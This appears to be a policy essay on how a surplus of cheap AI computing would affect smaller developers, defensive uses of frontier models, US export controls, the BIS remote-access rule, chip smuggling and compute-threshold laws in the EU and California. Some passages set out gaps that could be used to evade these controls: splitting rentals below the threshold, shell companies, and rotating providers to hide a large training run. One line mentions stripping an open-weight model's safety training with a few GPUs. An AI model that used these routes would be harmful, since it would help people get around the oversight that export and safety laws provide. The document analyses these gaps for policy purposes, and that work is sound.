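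The immediate effect on errors would be modest. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training computing. By that estimate, 3.3 times as much computing would reduce errors by 17%. The error gap between the leader and the mid-sized developer would shrink by about a third in the third case in the table of budgets, where only the leader cuts its spending.

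Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing probably can't fully catch up. They could invent better methods or copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders also have talented researchers, can run more experiments, and can copy methods in return. Their best option is distillation, which is training on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI guesses that this makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing, but probably not a tenfold one. Distillation works less well for very small models. On a set of hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

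*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) also finds that computing explains 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Further from the frontier, better techniques greatly reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Both findings suggest that smaller developers will keep reproducing older capabilities with less computing but struggle to match the newest models.

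A bust could change this if the leaders stopped adding computing while their rivals kept growing. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If a leader's computing stayed flat for one year while that of a rival with a tenth as much grew fourfold, the leader's advantage would shrink from 10 times to 2.5 times, which distillation might well make up for. This scenario seems most plausible for a rival with state funding.

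Surplus computing could also help smaller developers discover better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 advances used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have made about half of them. A separate limit on total computing, equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half. The study counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and the labs' secret advances. On the other hand, researchers under a strict limit would probably have found ways to use less computing.

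Renting eight H100s for a month costs about $17,000 at the November rent, so many groups can already do this kind of work. But the requirements are rising, and if the trend continues, the median advance in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Renting that many for a month costs about $2.2 million now and would cost $650,000 if rents fell 70%. Cheaper computing would therefore matter more for these larger experiments than for the small ones.

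The larger experiments may also matter more. Sanderson and colleagues found that three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 3.5, slightly more than the saving from a 70% price cut. The transformer reduced it by a factor of 20 to 50, but only in large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by one of Sanderson's coauthors, attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to advances that, like the transformer, depend on scale.

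Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, objects that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work at scale. Josephson replies that the leading labs' "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A week on 100 H100s costs about $50,000 now and would cost $15,000 after the cut. If Josephson is right, a glut would give many more groups a chance to find the most valuable improvements, and some of them would publish what they found.

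### Could early access strengthen defenses?

Leading AI developers usually discover a dangerous capability before others can reproduce it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this interval a critical period, when developers can warn governments and use their models to prepare defenses. For example, a lab whose model is unusually good at finding security flaws could help software companies fix them before criminals have a comparable model.

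A cut in computing prices would shorten the time before less careful developers can match a leading lab. Suppose a lab spends $100 million training a model with a new capability, and a careless developer has $1 million. If training costs fall 15-fold a year, the developer can afford an equivalent model after about 20 months. If computing prices also drop 70% at the start, the wait falls to about 15 months. A defense that takes a year to put in place would still be ready in time, but one that takes 18 months would be too late.

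In practice, someone often publishes a comparable model before either date. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. On that record, defenders would have at most about 12 months, with or without a glut. Developers' decisions about what and when to publish could easily matter more than a 70% fall in rents.

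Defenders could use the surplus as well. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders can compensate for a shrinking advantage in quality by running more copies of their models. An owner with idle GPUs and access to a leading closed model could search other people's software for flaws at little more than the running cost of 18 cents per GPU-hour. Attackers would have to pay the market rent and use a weaker model. But people would still have to install the fixes, and cheap computing wouldn't help much with old equipment that no longer gets updates.

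The reply is therefore fairly convincing for computer security, provided that the leaders stay ahead and use computing power for defense. A bust could undermine both conditions. A lab that had cut its training budget might not have a better model by the time others matched its current one, and a lab short of cash might not do security work for free.

Biology is harder to defend. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some specialized biology models also need very little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. At 40% of its top speed, one H100 could do that in about three days, for roughly $200. At that price, a shortage of computing isn't protecting anyone now, so a glut would make little difference. A glut would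 matter more for larger general-purpose models that could guide a novice through laboratory work, because training them is still expensive enough that a lower price would bring in new developers. Heim and Pilz want governments to watch for capabilities that are this hard to defend against and to be ready to restrict access to computing before those capabilities spread.

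## What could still limit who uses surplus computing?

Some people could not legally rent or buy a GPU however far rents fell. Governments restrict where chips can go and who can use them from abroad, and some laws put extra duties on anyone who trains a large enough model. Most of these limits work only if sellers find out who their customers are, and a seller with idle machines and loan payments due has good reason not to check carefully.

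### Export controls and used chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. It has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and it normally refused applications until 2026. That January, it began judging them case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that this could allow China to buy up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips it could make itself in 2026.

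Exporters have to certify, among other things, that the United States has enough supply. Certifying this could be difficult in a shortage but would be easy in a glut. Unless BIS changed the policy, a bust would make export licenses easier to get just as the chips became cheap.

Exporters also have to identify the eventual users and restrict resale. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), this is very hard to verify inside China, where a buyer can redirect chips after they arrive or hide the real user behind a shell company.

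Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. At the power figures used earlier, that is roughly 700,000 to a million GPUs, not far below IFP's estimate for the legal route. Part of the paper's evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because China records the country where a server was made and Taiwan records the country it ships to. Prices are better evidence, since servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits AI servers and little else.

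Prices that high suggest the machines were new, so there is still little evidence about used ones. A bust would put many more used chips on the market, often through bankruptcy sales. US controls follow a chip from one foreign owner to the next, even if the later owner had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But each seller usually checks only the next buyer. If 2% of sales go to a smuggler, a server that changes hands four times has about an 8% chance of reaching one. Nanos and colleagues think the United States is already the largest source of diverted chips, and a sale between two American companies normally needs no export license.

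### The remote-access rule

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100 chips could legally rent thousands of them in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote use, Gear Live reports. The Senate had not voted by the summer, and in early December Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as forthcoming.

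*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on November 19, regulates chip exports rather than remote access itself. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will supply a lot of computing to companies with their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future chip exports.

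The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The threshold for remote access is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), either at one data center or across several that work as one system. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

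| Use described earlier | H100s at once | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic project | 4 | 0.5% |
| Shared pool for 20 research groups | 143 | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning on a 32B model | 256 | 34% |
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 2,000 | 2.6 times |
| Training a model like Llama 3.1 405B | 16,000 | 21 times |

The threshold limits how many chips customers can use at once, but not for how long. If a data center had no other Chinese customers, a Chinese company could rent 750 of its H100s and complete a training run like DeepSeek-V3's in about five months. It could also rent 750 in each of several unconnected data centers, which would be enough for a lot of inference and small experiments. In a glut, many more small owners would be looking for customers like this.

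For everyone else, the rule has increased supply. According to a SemiAnalysis figure reported by 凤凰网, 300 megawatts of capacity need new tenants. That could power about 144,000 GB300s, which is less than 1% of the AI chips JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2026 but a lot for the small market in short contracts.

*B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centers in Asia are trying to rent this capacity to American customers. The startup Liquid Compute, whose prices are lower than those quoted earlier, found that the B300's hourly rent fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. The rule can't explain the whole fall, because it took effect only five days before the second figure. But sellers may have expected it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia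 had already imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas partners.

In Shenzhen, meanwhile, a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market, over seven times the average price in the trade statistics, although the servers may not be comparable. Renting became slightly cheaper for permitted customers, while excluded customers faced very high purchase prices. Smugglers profit from this gap, and a glut outside China could widen it by making the chips cheaper to obtain.

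A glut would also weaken the main threat behind the rule, which is losing access to new chips. BIS can block a data center's future chip purchases, and Nvidia can refuse to supply a partner that ignores its quota. That threat is serious while new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, but it would matter much less to an owner that already had more GPUs than it could rent out.

The rule has a large gap even without a glut. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

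### Why a desperate owner might check less

Under the BIS rule, data centers are expected to find out who owns or controls their customers. Refusing to ask is no defense, because US export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader duty for American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The November rule is narrower, and cloud companies still decide how much to ask most customers.

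Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 idle H100s, and a customer whose owners are hard to trace offers to rent them all for a year at $1 an hour each. After running costs of 18 cents an hour per chip, the contract would earn the neocloud about $7.2 million. In a shortage, it could turn the customer away and find another within a week, losing about $470,000 at November's rent. In a glut, there might be no other customer, so refusing could cost it the full $7.2 million.

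Suppose the neocloud sees a 10% chance of a $100 million penalty if it accepts. A healthy company would expect to lose $10 million on average and would refuse. A company with only $5 million left to lose would expect to lose $500,000 and might well accept.

Penalties on that scale are possible. Compute Law Blog puts the civil maximum at $374,474 per violation but notes that recent enforcement actions have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Managers also risk prison, and their company's bankruptcy wouldn't protect them. Prosecutors brought three smuggling cases in March 2026, according to AI Central.

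Lenders could make owners more careful about whom they rent to. Banks have reportedly paused loans for projects connected to Chinese tenants. But a bank that had taken over a defaulted cluster would also need rent, and it might know less about checking customers than the neocloud did.

### Chips that report their location

Chips would be harder to smuggle if their location could be verified. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in March 2026, proposed building tracking technology into exported chips, according to AI Central. BIS's summary of its November rule includes no such requirement.

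One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test with a server in Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause delays.

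This could be especially useful for secondhand chips, because a regulator could check a chip after its fourth sale without trusting any of the sellers. But most surplus chips would probably date from before any such law. Some might need a software update to run the test, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

A glut would also make missing chips harder to interpret. During a shortage, a chip that stops replying is suspicious, because its owner is giving up income by leaving it off. In a glut, many honest owners would have chips switched off or in storage. Location checks also can't identify remote users, so a GPU in Malaysia would pass whether a local university or a Chinese AI company was renting it.

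### Duties that depend on training compute

Laws in force in the European Union and California impose duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

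At 40% of its top speed, an H100 would take about 7 million hours to do 10^25 operations. Renting that much time would cost $21 million at November's rent and $6 million after a 70% cut. Reaching California's threshold would cost ten times as much in each case. A glut would bring more developers under these laws without any action by lawmakers, because the thresholds are set in operations, not dollars. But it would also make it easier for a developer to cross California's threshold while earning too little to face the heaviest duties.

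Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Based on the GPU-hours given earlier, a run like DeepSeek-V3's takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is already below the European threshold. If software improves at the rate of Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could match today's 10^25-operation model with 10^24 operations next year. A developer that crossed a threshold could also choose not to report it. If it rented from five struggling neoclouds in turn, none would see enough of the training to know that the law applied.

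### What checks would cost researchers

Strict checks would also burden universities and small nonprofits, because a check costs roughly the same for a small customer as for a large one. Suppose each check takes $500 of a provider's staff time. That is less than 0.01% of a year's rent for the 1,000-GPU contract above, but about 17 times the price of the computing for the $30 experiment on an 8B model's internals. A provider that had just laid off staff might stop accepting small customers from abroad.

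Researchers in the five countries with new license requirements would also find it harder to buy surplus GPUs from American sellers. If a Brazilian university wanted to buy 64 used H100s from a bankrupt American neocloud, the seller would generally need an export license first. The wait could use up part of the discount, or the seller could choose an American buyer to avoid applying. The university could avoid the export by renting the same GPUs remotely.

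Providers could reduce the burden by matching the checks to the size of the rental. BIS's threshold already does this to some extent, since even the shared pool of 143 GPUs is less than a fifth of it. A provider might ask for only a university email address and a payment card for rentals of up to 64 H100s, and investigate ownership for larger ones. One customer could still exceed the BIS threshold by opening 12 accounts with 64 GPUs each. A provider could look for accounts with the same payment details, but it wouldn't see accounts at other companies.

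A trusted organization could instead check each research institution once, and every provider could accept the result. NAIRR already checks whether its applicants are eligible, and CAIS has relied on Schmidt Sciences' choice of grantees. Groups that train models from scratch sometimes need as many GPUs as a startup, so this would work better for them than a size limit. Independent researchers would need an approved institution to vouch for them, and the institution would have to keep outsiders from using its account.

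Neither arrangement would stop someone from using a few GPUs for an hour to remove an open-weight model's safety training. Strict identity checks probably wouldn't either, because that person could rent under their real name without explaining the job, or buy a used GPU. For rentals that small, strict checks would probably do more to slow down researchers than to prevent misuse.
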